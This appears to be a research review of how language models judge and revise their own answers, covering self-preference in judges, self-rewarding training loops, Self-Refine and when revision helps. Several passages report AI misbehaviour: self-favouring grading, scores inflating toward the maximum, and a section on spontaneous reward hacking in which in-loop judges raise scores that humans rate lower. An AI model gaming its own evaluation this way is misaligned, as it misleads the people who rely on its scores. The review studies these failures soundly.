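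Whether a self-grading model passes a wrong answer out of favouritism or ignorance makes little immediate difference, but the remedies differ. Hiding the author's name might reduce favouritism, while ignorance requires a judge that knows more. Using another model as the judge may not be enough, as *Who Judges Matters* (2026) cites evidence that judges also favour models that behave like them. Chen and colleagues found that reasoning before the verdict reduced undeserved self-preference. Roytburg and colleagues, using the stricter control, found mixed effects, including increases for some Qwen models.

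### What an author label does

An answer's style can reveal its author even when the prompt does not. *Beyond the Surface* (2025) found that answer style and the judge's training data both affect self-preference. Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026) removed style altogether in *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* by having ten models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, each select 20 story elements from the same list of 200. All ten models rated the selections on a scale from 1 to 7.

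Without labels, seven of the ten judges gave their own selections a higher average score, but other judges often scored those selections highly too. After the researchers adjusted for the quality of the selections and the strictness of the judges, and excluded two judges whose scores hardly varied, the remaining advantage for a judge's own selections was 0.003 points.

Judges were told that a selection was either "your own selection" or the work of "another language model". The first label led to higher average scores whether or not it was true. Selections that really were the judge's own averaged 4.92 with the first label and 4.50 with the second, while other models' selections averaged 4.91 and 4.48. All ten judges gave higher scores to selections labelled as their own. A grading prompt should therefore leave out who wrote the answer.

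In contrast, the medical study *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026) found that every judge ranked its own unlabelled answer higher than the rest of the panel did. This could happen without the judges recognising their own writing, because a model that favours a certain kind of answer will tend both to write it and to rank it highly. The result also depends on the measure. One judge, Terra, marked its own answers strictly but other models' answers even more strictly. It scored its own answers 0.75 points lower than the other judges did on a five-point scale, yet ranked them above 93.7% of competing answers.

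### Errors that a model corrects only in someone else's text

*Self-Correction Bench* tests whether a model overlooks an error because the error is in its own text, which is different from favouring its own answer. In one example, the question is 1 + 1, and the researcher puts the answer 3 either in the user's message or at the start of the model's reply, then lets the model continue. Only the location of the error changes, so a model that corrects the user but not itself must know enough to spot the error.

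The size of this blind spot is

blind spot = 1 − (accuracy with the error in the model's text / accuracy with the error in the user's text)

If a model reaches the right answer 80% of the time when the user made the error and 28% of the time when the error is in its own reply, the blind spot is 1 − 28/80, or 65%. The average over 14 open models, none of them trained for long reasoning, was 64.5%. Claude Sonnet 4, a commercial model from 2025, had a blind spot of 41.4%.

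The blind spot probably comes from the models' training data. Ordinary instruction data consists mostly of polished answers, and a typical example contains no words such as "Wait" or "Hmm" that introduce a correction. In two data sets written by reasoning models, the median example contained 30 of these words in one and 170 in the other. Adding "Wait" after the error reduced the blind spot by 89.3% on average, and training on 5,306 examples of corrected errors reduced it by 76.0%. Newer reasoning models, which routinely write such corrections, should therefore have a smaller blind spot.

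Besides the inserted errors, the benchmark includes errors that models had made themselves and left uncorrected. When these appeared in a user's message, the models caught only 4.3–10.8% of them. Moving an answer into a new prompt takes little effort and sometimes helps, but it leaves most natural errors undetected. A better prompt might expose some of these, but others occur because the model lacks the relevant knowledge.

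### Training a model on its own grades

If a model's judgement is only slightly better than chance, a developer can still use it to choose between answers. Training on it is riskier, especially if the trained model then judges the next round of answers. In *Self-Rewarding Language Models* (2024), Yuan and colleagues built such a loop. A model writes several answers to a question, scores each out of 5, and pairs its highest-scoring answer with its lowest-scoring one. They then train the model on these pairs with DPO, and the new version writes and scores the answers in the next round.

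This loop trains the model to write answers but not to judge them. *Meta-Rewarding Language Models* (2024) adds a step that trains it to judge. The model writes seven answers per question and judges each one 11 times. It then takes the answer whose scores vary most and compares its judgements of that answer in pairs. The best and worst judgements form another preference pair for training, so the model learns to judge from its own comparisons.

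The researchers ran four rounds with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, which they had first trained on answers ranked by people. They trained the judge only in the first two rounds. The table compares the result with a Self-Rewarding loop that had the same control on answer length. The length-adjusted win rate is against GPT-4 Turbo on everyday questions, as judged by a GPT-4 model. For the other two rows, the models judged answers that Llama-3-8B-Instruct had written before training.

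| | Before training | Self-Rewarding | Meta-Rewarding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Win rate | 22.9% | 35.5% | 39.4% |
| Agreement with GPT-4 on the model's own highest- and lowest-scoring answers | 55.8% | 64.4% | 64.5% |
| Agreement with GPT-4 on pairs where GPT-4 had a clear preference | 56.0% | 53.0% | 57.4% |

The model's answers improved a lot, although GPT-4 judged them and may share some of the model's preferences. The model's judging improved much less, by 1.4 points on 170 pairs with a clear GPT-4 preference, which amounts to two or three pairs. The model was better at judging answers at the extremes of its own scale, where agreement reached 79.3% excluding ties, but about half of those comparisons were ties. By the fourth round, training the judge had made almost no difference to this measure.

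Scores also drifted towards the maximum, with the average rising from 4.1 to more than 4.7 after two rounds. When the model compared two judgements with different scores, it preferred the one that gave the higher score 63.0% of the time in the first round and 97.7% in the second. Training therefore rewarded high scores whether or not the answers deserved them. The judge also began to give scores such as 4.75 and 4.9, although the prompt called for whole points. These fractional scores did at least separate some of the answers near the top.

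As with DLMA's contrastive score, the improvement did not extend well to answers the model had not written. Agreement with people's rankings of those answers rose at first, but the gain did not last through the later rounds. But training on the verdicts of an outside judge, the much larger reward model Starling-RM-34B, gave a lower win rate after one round (24.6%, compared with 27.9% for Meta-Rewarding), possibly because Starling favoured long answers.

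Song and colleagues found a more general limit when they repeated self-training on school mathematics. The generation–verification gap fell almost to zero within two or three rounds, at about the same speed for models with 7 to 72 billion parameters. The models also produced less varied solutions. The chance of getting at least one correct solution in many attempts at a problem fell, probably because the models had rejected unusual but correct solutions.

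### When a model's two judgements disagree

A model trained with DPO contains a second judge besides the one that writes scores. The shift in an answer's log-probability from the frozen reference copy can itself serve as a reward:

implicit reward = β × [log P(answer | question) − log P_ref(answer | question)] + a term that depends only on the question

The last term is the same for all answers to a question, so it cancels when we compare them. Suppose training raises the log-probability of the 450 g answer from −42 to −38 and that of the 500 g answer from −35 to −34. The 500 g answer is still more probable, but the 450 g answer has the higher implicit reward because its log-probability rose more. With β at 0.1, the rewards differ by 0.1 × (4 − 1) = 0.3, and the Bradley–Terry formula gives the 450 g answer a 57% chance of being preferred.

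If the self-rewarding loop works, this reward and the written scores should mostly agree. Zhou, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Consistency of the Internal Reward Models Improves Self-Rewarding Language Models*, found that the two disagreed on 48–52% of pairs in Mistral-7B, about the rate expected by chance. They disagreed almost as often on pairs the model had just trained on. The implicit reward usually stays close to the training labels, so the model's written scores now contradicted many of the labels its earlier version had supplied.

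The proposed remedy for this disagreement, self-consistent internal rewards (SCIR), has both judges give a probability that the first answer in each pair is better. When one judge is confident, with a probability above 0.7, an extra loss pulls the other judge's probability towards that value. DPO then trains only on pairs for which both judges prefer the same answer. To reduce other biases, SCIR averages the written judge's output over four prompts and lowers the scores of long answers.

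The table shows Mistral-7B's length-adjusted win rate against GPT-4 Turbo after three rounds, starting from 10–11%.

| Source of the preference labels | Win rate |
|---|---|
| Written scores | 10.7% |
| Implicit reward | 14.2% |
| A separately trained reward model | 15.9% |
| SCIR | 24.9% |

On RewardBench, the verdicts both judges agreed on were more accurate than either judge's verdicts alone. But both judges are parts of one model, so they can make the same mistake. Accuracy on school mathematics stayed at about 36.5%, and the MMLU score hardly changed. The win rate improved because answers to everyday requests became more appealing, and there was no sign of better reasoning or greater knowledge.

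The experiments also show how self-grading can reward length. With written scores as labels, the stronger Mistral-7B-Instruct raised its ordinary win rate from 16.1% to 28.4% in three rounds, but its answers became 85% longer and its length-adjusted win rate rose only from 23.5% to 24.0%.

### Ranking answers that are all correct

Self-judgement seems most useful where a verifier gives every solution the same score. Even if a model solves a problem correctly in every attempt, one solution may be clearer than another. Hiss, Dekoninck and Vechev (2026), in *Learning from Saturated Data*, tested whether such differences can help a model with harder problems. They used Qwen3-1.7B-Base and 2,302 GSM8K questions that the model had answered correctly in every sampled attempt.

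The small model compared its correct solutions to each question in pairs, and each solution's score was its share of wins. The much stronger Qwen3-30B ranked the same solutions. The correlation between the two rankings was −0.2, where 1 means the same order and −1 the reverse, so the small model's preferences matched the stronger model's slightly less well than random ones would. Ranking the solutions by how certain the small model was of each token while writing was simpler and gave a much higher correlation with Qwen3-30B's ranking, 0.56.

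The researchers then trained the model either with DPO, using only the best and worst solution to each question, or with a ranking method called σ-RRHF, using all of them. σ-RRHF penalizes every pair in which the lower-ranked solution has the higher average log-probability per token, and it also trains the model to imitate the top solution. The table gives the model's accuracy on the GSM8K test, which was 67.8% before training.

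| Source of the ranking | DPO on the best and worst | Training on the full ranking |
|---|---|---|
| The model itself | 69.3% | 55.4% |
| Random order | 67.7% | 64.6% |
| The model's certainty | 71.2% | 70.5% |
| Qwen3-30B | 75.5% | 70.3% |

Full-ranking training on random rankings, which contain no information, lowered the score by 3.3 points, so part of the drop to 55.4% came from the method. The model's own rankings lowered it by another 9.1 points because they were systematically misleading. With eight solutions, the full ranking contains 28 pairs, and each can push the model in the wrong direction. DPO uses one pair and limits how far the model moves from its starting point. Hiss and colleagues consider these differences a plausible explanation but did not test them separately.

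They also don't explain why DPO gained 1.5 points from a judge that tended to disagree with the stronger one. The average correlation covers all positions in the ranking, so the model might still have chosen the top and bottom reasonably well. The gain is small and comes from a single 1.7-billion-parameter model. In the instruction-tuned version of that model, DPO with self-judgement barely changed the score (84.3% before, 84.1% after).

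The full ranking is sometimes the better choice. On long sums of additions and subtractions, where the model's rankings agreed weakly with those of Qwen3-30B (correlation 0.19), training on the full ranking raised accuracy from 10.6% to 21.2%, while DPO reached 14.0%. Imitating the correct solutions without any ranking gave 19.4%, so the self-judgement added little. The more of a judge's verdicts a method uses, the more its results depend on the quality of the judge, so it is worth comparing a sample of self-judgements with a stronger judge's before training.

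### Which qualities a model can judge in its own work

The evidence varies with the quality being judged, and much of it comes from small or older models. For safety, it comes mainly from DLMA's contrastive score rather than written grades.

| Quality | Where self-judgement was informative | Where it was weak or misleading |
|---|---|---|
| Style | Some models preferred stronger models' writing to their own, according to earlier work cited by Davidson and colleagues | Self-grading rewarded longer answers in the experiments of Zhou, Guo and colleagues |
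| Instruction-following | Training on self-judgements raised win rates on everyday questions in *Meta-Rewarding Language Models* | Scores drifted to the maximum, and judgements of other authors' answers improved little |
| Factual truth | GPT-5.4 could often check basketball scores it could not recall | Song and colleagues found gains below one point when older models checked their own answers |
| Reasoning errors | Filtering raised Qwen-2 72B's sudoku accuracy from 8.8% to 25.8% | Smaller models gained nothing on sudoku, and Qwen2.5-72B usually preferred its own wrong solutions in mathematics |
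| Safety | DLMA's score agreed with people on about 80% of pairs that the models had written themselves | The score was close to chance on answers from elsewhere |

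## When revising after self-critique improves the answer

The generation–verification gap measures how much a model gains by discarding some of its answers. In self-refinement, the model writes a new answer, which can correct a mistake but can also introduce one, for example by changing a correct 450 g to 500 g.

### The Self-Refine loop

Madaan, Tandon and colleagues (2023), in *Self-Refine*, had one model write an answer, criticise it and revise it, using three different prompts and no training:

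1. The model writes a first answer.
2. The model writes feedback on its current answer.
3. If the feedback contains a signal to stop, or after a fixed number of rounds (at most four in the experiments), the loop returns the current answer.
4. Otherwise, the model writes a new answer with the question and all earlier answers and feedback in its prompt, and the loop goes back to step 2.

In one example, a user mentions an interest in table tennis, and the model replies that it's a great way to socialise and stay active. According to the feedback, the reply contains nothing about the game and shows little understanding of the user. The revised reply mentions quick reflexes and asks whether the user has played before.

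The prompts contain examples of good feedback for each task, so the model gets some outside guidance on what to look for. The table shows GPT-4's results. For the first three tasks, the figures are the shares of comparisons each version won, as judged by people or by GPT-4 in their place.

| Task | First answer | After Self-Refine |
|---|---|---|
| Replying in a conversation | 25.4% | 74.6% |
| Reversing the sentiment of a review | 3.8% | 36.2% |
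| Inventing acronyms | 30.4% | 56.0% |
| Making code more readable | 27.4% | 56.2% |
| Making code faster | 27.3% | 36.0% |
| Using 20–30 given concepts in a text | 15.0% | 45.0% |
| School mathematics | 92.9% | 93.1% |

Revising after self-critique improves answers a lot where quality is a matter of preference, but hardly at all in mathematics. In 94% of math cases, ChatGPT's feedback was that everything looked good. The gain in mathematics rose to more than 5 points when an outside source told the model whether its answer was wrong.

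Madaan and colleagues examined 35 failed revisions of code and mathematics by hand and found that most failures came from the critique. The model suggested an unsuitable fix in 61% of cases, misplaced the error in 33%, and failed to carry out good advice in only 6%. Specific feedback also worked better than generic feedback. When asked to reverse the sentiment of reviews, ChatGPT succeeded in 43.2% of cases with specific feedback, 31.2% with generic feedback and none without feedback.

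### Reasoning without outside feedback

Huang, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet*, tested similar loops on questions with one correct answer. The questions came from GSM8K and from CommonSenseQA, a set of multiple-choice questions about everyday knowledge. For the last column of the table, they used the correct answers to stop the loop as soon as the model was right.

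| Model and test | First answer | One revision | Two revisions | Stopped when correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, GSM8K | 75.9% | 75.1% | 74.7% | 84.3% |
| GPT-4, GSM8K | 95.5% | 91.5% | 89.0% | 97.5% |
| GPT-3.5, CommonSenseQA | 75.8% | 38.1% | 41.8% | 89.7% |
| GPT-4, CommonSenseQA | 82.0% | 79.5% | 80.0% | 85.5% |

Accuracy fell in every case when the correct answers were not available. However, GPT-4 answered only 200 questions per test, so its 4-point drop on GSM8K after one revision amounts to eight questions. Huang and colleagues attribute the declines to the models' inability to judge their own reasoning. In CommonSenseQA, the wrong options often look relevant, and asking the model to find problems can push it towards one of them.

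The last column doesn't show self-correction, because the model revised only answers that the answer key marked wrong, so it could never change a right answer. It could also guess repeatedly. CommonSenseQA questions have five options, so picking a new option at random after each rejection would raise GPT-3.5's accuracy from 75.8% to about 88% in two rounds, close to the 89.7% it reached.

These results are compatible with Self-Refine's, since both groups found that unaided revision did little or nothing for mathematics. A revision can improve a dull reply without first proving it wrong, because many better replies exist, but changing a mathematics answer helps only if the answer was wrong.

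Part of Self-Refine's gain on other tasks may also come from better instructions. In the task with 20–30 concepts, the feedback prompt gave more information about what the text had to contain than the first prompt did. With the original prompts, self-correction raised the score from 44.0% to 67.0% in one run and from 53.0% to 61.1% in a second. When Huang and colleagues put the clearer instructions in the first prompt, the first answer scored 81.8% and self-correction lowered the score to 75.1%.

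That test covered only one of Self-Refine's seven tasks, so it doesn't explain all of the gains. Madaan and colleagues also compared one refined answer with four first answers from ChatGPT, and people preferred the refined one to all four. But the four answers came from the original prompt, so better instructions could still account for the preference.

### The condition for a gain

Let *a* be the share of first answers that are right, *b* the share of right answers that revision breaks, and *c* the share of wrong answers that it repairs. The accuracy after revision is

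a(1 − b) + (1 − a)c

Subtracting *a* gives the change in accuracy:

change = (1 − a)c − ab

Revision therefore helps only when (1 − a)c is greater than ab. Suppose it breaks 6% of right answers and repairs 20% of wrong ones. If 40 of 100 answers are right at first, revision breaks 2.4 of them on average and repairs 12 of the other 60, so accuracy rises to 49.6%. If 80 are right at first, revision at the same rates breaks 4.8 and repairs 4 of the other 20, so accuracy falls to 79.2%.

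Setting the change to zero gives the break-even accuracy:

a = c / (b + c)

In the example, the break-even accuracy is 0.20 / 0.26, or 76.9%. For GPT-3.5's ordinary self-feedback in the Self-Contrast experiments, it is 74%. The model's accuracy was already 76%, so revision did not improve it.

*A Probabilistic Inference Scaling Theory for LLM Self-Correction* (2025) derives the same expression as the limit of repeated revision. If *b* and *c* stay the same in every round, a model that starts at 40% accuracy rises to 49.6%, 56.7% and 62.0% in the first three rounds and approaches 76.9%. A model that starts at 80% falls towards the same value. In practice, *c* is likely to shrink over a set of questions, because the model fixes the easy errors in the early rounds and the remaining errors are harder.

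### Repairs and breakages in newer models

In *When Should LLMs Trust Their Own Revisions?*, Zhang (2026) counted repairs (wrong answers corrected) and breakages (correct answers made wrong) in 29 open models. Revision lowered accuracy for 20 of 28 models on BoolQ (yes-or-no questions about a passage), 10 of 28 on GSM8K, and 9 of 26 on Corr2Cause (whether a causal claim follows from given correlations). The table shows some of the results, with break-even points calculated from the repair and breakage counts.

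| Model and test | Right at first | Broken | Repaired | Break-even | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Olmo-3.1-32B, BoolQ | 86% | 1.4% | 20.7% | 94% | +1.7 points |
| Llama-3.1-70B, BoolQ | 89% | 5.4% | 35.0% | 87% | −1.1 points |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-14B, GSM8K | 80% | 4.2% | 48.1% | 92% | +6.5 points |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, Corr2Cause | 67% | 3.3% | 40.1% | 92% | +11.2 points |

Llama-3.1-70B corrected a larger share of its errors than Olmo did but still lost accuracy because it also changed more right answers to wrong ones. For an accurate model, keeping right answers unchanged matters more than finding every error.

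The largest gain on GSM8K, 25.5 points for Llama-3.1-8B, may have come partly from correcting the format of answers rather than their reasoning. The model started at only 17.4%, and Zhang shows that the way a program extracts the final answer can change the results.

The wording of the revision prompt also affects the balance between corrections and new errors. Zhang gave 11 models five revision prompts for the same BoolQ answers. All five lowered average accuracy, but the neutral prompt lowered it least. Prompts that pushed the models to switch answers added more errors than corrections.

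In *When Does Intrinsic Self-Correction Help?*, Stav, Berlowitz and colleagues (2026) found better results for tasks whose answers are easy to check. One was satisfiability, in which the model must assign true or false to each variable so that a logical formula holds. Finding an assignment is hard, but checking one only requires plugging in the values. Revision raised accuracy from 75.6% to 93.6% for Claude Haiku 4.5 and from 97% to 100% for Gemini 3 Pro Preview. Neither model changed a correct answer to a wrong one.

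The same Haiku model behaved very differently on multiple-choice questions from Humanity's Last Exam, a test of expert knowledge. It changed 77% of its right answers and corrected 12% of its wrong ones, so its second answer was almost a new guess. Accuracy still rose from 11.0% to 13.5% because the model had so few right answers to lose, though chance could explain the difference. The procedures also differed, because the model wrote a separate critique for the exam questions but not for the formulas.

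Self-critique can also worsen the answers of models trained to reason at length. In *Beyond Output Critique*, Wan, Zhou and colleagues (2026) applied one round of Self-Refine to DeepSeek-R1's solutions to the Game of 24, in which the player must combine four numbers to make 24. Accuracy fell from 84.7% to 52.0%, because the model changed 45% of its right answers to wrong ones. When it instead wrote down the variables, constraints and type of problem before trying again, its accuracy was 85.7%. The same method raised the weaker GPT-4o-mini's accuracy from 38.8% to 87.8%. A clearer statement of the task can therefore be more useful than a critique, as it was in Huang and colleagues' test of the first prompt.

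### How much explicit feedback adds

*RefineBench* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2025) separates finding what is wrong with an answer from correcting it. The benchmark contains 1,000 problems in 11 fields, including law, mathematics and the humanities. Each problem has a checklist of about ten yes-or-no criteria, and an answer passes only if GPT-4.1 judges that it meets all of them.

Each model had five turns, including its first answer. In self-refinement, it could revise its answer or stop, but it received no feedback. In guided refinement, it received feedback after each turn on which criteria it had missed.

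| Model | First answer | Fifth turn, alone | Fifth turn, guided |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 29.5% | 31.3% | 94.7% |
| GPT-5 | 27.5% | 29.1% | 79.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 18.7% | 20.8% | 98.4% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 8.1% | 7.9% | 91.4% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.4% | 1.0% | 30.1% |

Without feedback, Gemini 2.5 Pro reached 31.3%, the best result among 34 models. Most of the shortfall came from not having the criteria. Gemini reached 75.8% when given the whole checklist, even without being told which items it had missed. Models given only half of the criteria met those but made little progress on the rest.

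The guided scores don't measure how well models would use ordinary comments, because the feedback came from the same checklist as the grade. For most problems, language models had drafted that checklist from a reference answer, so the criteria could reveal part of the solution. Answers also had to meet every criterion, so the scores miss partial improvements. Results varied by field, and in law, without feedback, Claude Opus 4.1 gained 7.8 points and Gemini 2.5 Pro gained 5.0.

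Newer models can still fail to use detailed feedback. *CCTU* (2026) tests models that must call software tools while obeying complex constraints. Given detailed feedback on its errors, Claude Opus 4.6 corrected 65.4% of them, and every other model tested corrected fewer than 60%. Longer reasoning helped some models but made others less likely to correct their errors, apparently because they persisted with the wrong approach.

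Small models struggle to correct their mistakes even when they are given the right answer to help them write the critique. Igitkhanian and Arakelyan (2026) tested models with 1.5 to 8 billion parameters on arithmetic and logic in *More Yap Less Meaning*. After a wrong answer, the model was given its own reasoning and the correct result, and had to write a hint that didn't include the result. It then retried the question with the hint. For the rice question, a useful hint would be to work out the amount per person first.

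Accuracy rose by only 4.4 points on average. The models retried only the questions they had got wrong, so accuracy could not fall. Some retries would have succeeded without a hint, so the hints may have contributed less than 4.4 points. Many hints were too general or illogical, and longer hints were associated with smaller gains.

Igitkhanian and Arakelyan argue that a model that can't explain its error when it can see the answer is unlikely to explain it when it can't. This is plausible for models of the size they tested, but the guided results in RefineBench show that much larger models can use outside information well.

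### Better wording without better meaning

Revision can also improve one quality of a text and leave another unchanged. In *What Does LLM Refinement Actually Improve?*, Tan, Zhu and colleagues (2026) had models translate literary texts and then revise their own translations. Professional translators scored the translations before and after revision. The table shows the change in points on scales up to 100. Accuracy (also called adequacy) means how faithfully the translation conveys the original.

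| Model | Accuracy | Fluency | Style and terminology |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | −1.2 | +0.7 | +6.5 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | −0.6 | +1.6 | +6.6 |
| Qwen3-235B | −2.3 | +2.2 | +4.6 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | +3.0 | +4.5 | +3.7 |

Revision improved accuracy only for GPT-OSS-120B, whose first translations were the least accurate. In a separate test, DeepSeek-V3's revised translations beat its first ones in almost every decided comparison on fluency. On accuracy, they won 37 of 40 for Spanish but only 14 of 27 for German.

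The model's own probabilities fit this pattern. After four rounds of sentence-by-sentence revision, the average log-probability per token of DeepSeek-V3's translation had risen by 0.057 when the model was given only the translation, but had fallen by 0.175 when it was also given the original. The revised text was more natural to the model but less closely tied to the source. DeepSeek-V3 was also no more likely to change words it had been uncertain about than other words. Tan and colleagues conclude that the model rewrites the text in its preferred style instead of searching for errors.

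Writing a critique first didn't improve the revisions here. When DeepSeek-V3 listed the errors before revising, the translators' overall score rose by 1.7 points, compared with 7.8 when the prompt only asked for a better translation. For GPT-5.2, the two methods were almost equal.

The reviser must also be capable enough to improve the draft. When the weaker Qwen2.5-14B revised DeepSeek-V3's translations once, their score on an automatic metric with a maximum of 100 fell from 85.7 to 75.9. When DeepSeek-V3 revised Qwen's translations, their score rose from 64.8 to 83.1.

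### When the score rises but the quality does not

A revision loop often uses the judge's score to decide whether an answer has improved. But the score only estimates quality, and revision can raise it by exploiting the judge's errors. If a judge gives too much credit for dramatic language, an author model that follows its advice will add more in every round, and the score will keep rising even after readers find the text overwritten. The risk is greater when the same model writes and judges, because it may overvalue the same feature in both roles.

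Pan, He and colleagues (2024), in *Spontaneous Reward Hacking in Iterative Self-Refinement*, tested this with 23 personal essays that people had written for college applications. One copy of a model scored each essay from 1 to 10 and wrote suggestions, and another copy revised the essay. They repeated this five times. Three kinds of judge then provided scores for comparison:

- The in-loop judge gave the feedback and could see earlier rounds.
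- A separate judge was the same model with the same instructions, but it saw one essay at a time and had no influence on the revisions.
- Human judges also saw one essay at a time. Three people scored each essay, and nobody scored two versions from the same series.

All the judges used the same criteria. With GPT-3.5, the in-loop judge and the human judges gave the original essays similar scores. The in-loop scores then rose well above the human ones and stayed high, while the human scores fell in the last round. This is reward hacking, in which a system raises its measured reward without achieving what the reward was meant to measure. The growing conversation was enough to cause it, without any training.

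The separate judge's scores stayed close to the human ones, so the problem wasn't simply that a language model was grading essays. The context shared by the author and the in-loop judge mattered more. The gap was clear when both had the same number of earlier rounds in context, and it was wider with three rounds than with one. When one had three rounds and the other had one, the gap was no longer statistically significant. Earlier scores in a prompt can also act as anchors, but this alone doesn't explain the rise, because the random low scores in the anchoring experiment pulled new ratings down.

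People and the in-loop judge agreed on continued improvement only in grammar and punctuation. For depth, detail and style, the human scores levelled off after the first revision or later fell. The gap between the human and judge scores was smaller with GPT-4, whose later essays people rated more highly. The experiment used only 23 essays and two models that are now several generations old, so the size of the gap may differ today. But checking for it with a separate judge that has no history takes little effort.

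### Training a critic on the revisions it produces

Like RefCritic, two other methods reward a critic for the revisions its critiques lead to. One is CTRL, which Xie, Chen and colleagues (2025) used for programming in *Teaching Language Models to Critique via Reinforcement Learning*. They trained one copy of Qwen2.5-Coder-32B as the critic, while a frozen copy wrote and revised the programs.

In the first stage, the critic wrote a critique of each program using its test results. Xie and colleagues then trained it to write the same critiques without seeing them. In the second stage, the critic wrote several critiques of each program, and the frozen copy revised the program after each one. A critique received a reward of 1 if the revised program passed all the tests and 0 if it didn't, and GRPO made the successful critiques more likely.

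The table shows results on CodeContests, a set of difficult programming problems. Repairs and breakages are both shares of all problems, so the change in accuracy is repairs minus breakages.

| Source of the feedback | Solved | Repaired | Broken |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (first program) | 7.88% | – | – |
| The untrained model's critique | 8.36% | 2.30% | 1.82% |
| Test results without a critique | 8.97% | 2.42% | 1.33% |
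| The untrained model's critique of the test results | 11.76% | 3.88% | 0.00% |
| CTRL after the first stage | 8.36% | 3.52% | 3.03% |
| CTRL after both stages | 11.76% | 4.73% | 0.85% |
| CTRL, three rounds | 15.15% | 8.12% | 0.85% |

One round of revision with the fully trained critic, which saw no test results, solved as many problems as revision with critiques based on those results. After only the first stage of training, the critic led the model to fix more wrong solutions but also break more correct ones, and accuracy was the same as with the untrained critic. The second stage bases the critic's reward on the final program, which penalises critiques that lead the model to replace a correct solution with a wrong one. The critic also helped GPT-4o, a stronger model.

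In *Training Language Model to Critique for Better Refinement*, Yu, Xiang and colleagues (2025) extended the idea to tasks without tests, such as conversation and summarisation. Their method, refinement-oriented critique optimization (RCO), generates four critiques of each answer and five revisions from each critique. Qwen-2.5-72B compares every revision with the original answer in both orders. A critique's reward is the share of comparisons that its revisions win, counting a tie as half a win.

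GPT-4 then compared new revisions with the original answers. The table shows the revisions' average score across five tasks, with ties again counting as half.

| Critic | Before training | Trained on preferences between critiques | RCO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 70.8% | 72.3% | 81.1% |
| Llama-2-13B | 73.5% | 73.5% | 81.9% |
| Llama-3-8B | 75.8% | 72.9% | 84.3% |

For the middle column, Qwen-2.5-72B directly chose the better of two critiques. This helped little and made the Llama-3 critic worse. A critique can look thorough without being useful for revising the answer.

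A model judge supplied RCO's reward, and another model judged most of the results, so some of the gain could come from revisions that appeal to models more than to people, as in the essay experiment. But Yu and colleagues also report higher accuracy on benchmarks with reference answers or tests, so this probably doesn't explain the whole gain. The evidence for CTRL is firmer because programs determined both its reward and its results, but CTRL needs problems with good tests.

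### When to revise, resample, seek feedback or stop

Revision without outside feedback is most promising when the answer is easy to check or when the aim is better style. It makes sense to put the criteria in the first prompt before adding a revision loop, since this alone may produce the same improvement. For questions with known answers, a developer can then measure *b* and *c*, but the sample must be large. With 200 answers and an accuracy of 80%, only 40 are wrong, so a measured repair rate of 20% has a margin of error of about 12 percentage points.

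If a revised answer is no better than a new guess, it's better to generate several independent answers and combine them. Huang and colleagues compared a majority vote with a debate, in which copies of GPT-3.5 read and revised each other's answers. With nine answers per GSM8K question, the vote reached 88.2% and the debate 83.0%. For essays and most programs, a judge or a test has to select the answer instead of a vote. Independent answers also don't build on one another. Xie and colleagues simulated a model that solves 10% of problems per attempt. With a critic that preserves 90% of right solutions and repairs 30% of wrong ones, repeated revision would move the model's success rate towards 75%, whereas each independent attempt would still have a 10% chance of success.

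Outside feedback is worth getting when the model can't tell whether its answer is wrong. Even a pass-or-fail test result helps, because the model can leave a passing answer unrevised. *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026) surveyed 1,250 papers and found that almost all new systems for refining answers base their critiques on an outside signal, such as a test run, a retrieved document or a solver.

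A developer can also decide whether to revise each answer separately. Zhang trained small classifiers to predict whether revision would help, based on the first answer and the model's confidence in it. For Qwen2.5-7B on BoolQ, revising every answer lowered accuracy from 80.8% to 72.3%, while revising only the selected answers raised it to 86.0%. For Qwen3-Coder-30B on Corr2Cause, revising every answer raised accuracy from 56.1% to 83.7%, but revising only the selected answers left it at 56.1%. Zhang describes these results as exploratory. The classifiers learned from verified answers, so this method too relies on information from outside the model.

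Most of the improvement usually comes in the first rounds. In Self-Refine's task with 20–30 concepts, the average score rose by 11.3 points in the first round, 6.4 in the second and 3.0 in the third. The model's own decision to stop is unreliable. In RefineBench, models typically stopped around the third or fourth turn, with most answers still failing. A rising score from the in-loop judge is also a poor reason to continue. It is safer to keep every version, have a separate judge compare the newest with the best so far without seeing the history, and stop when that judge no longer prefers the newest.
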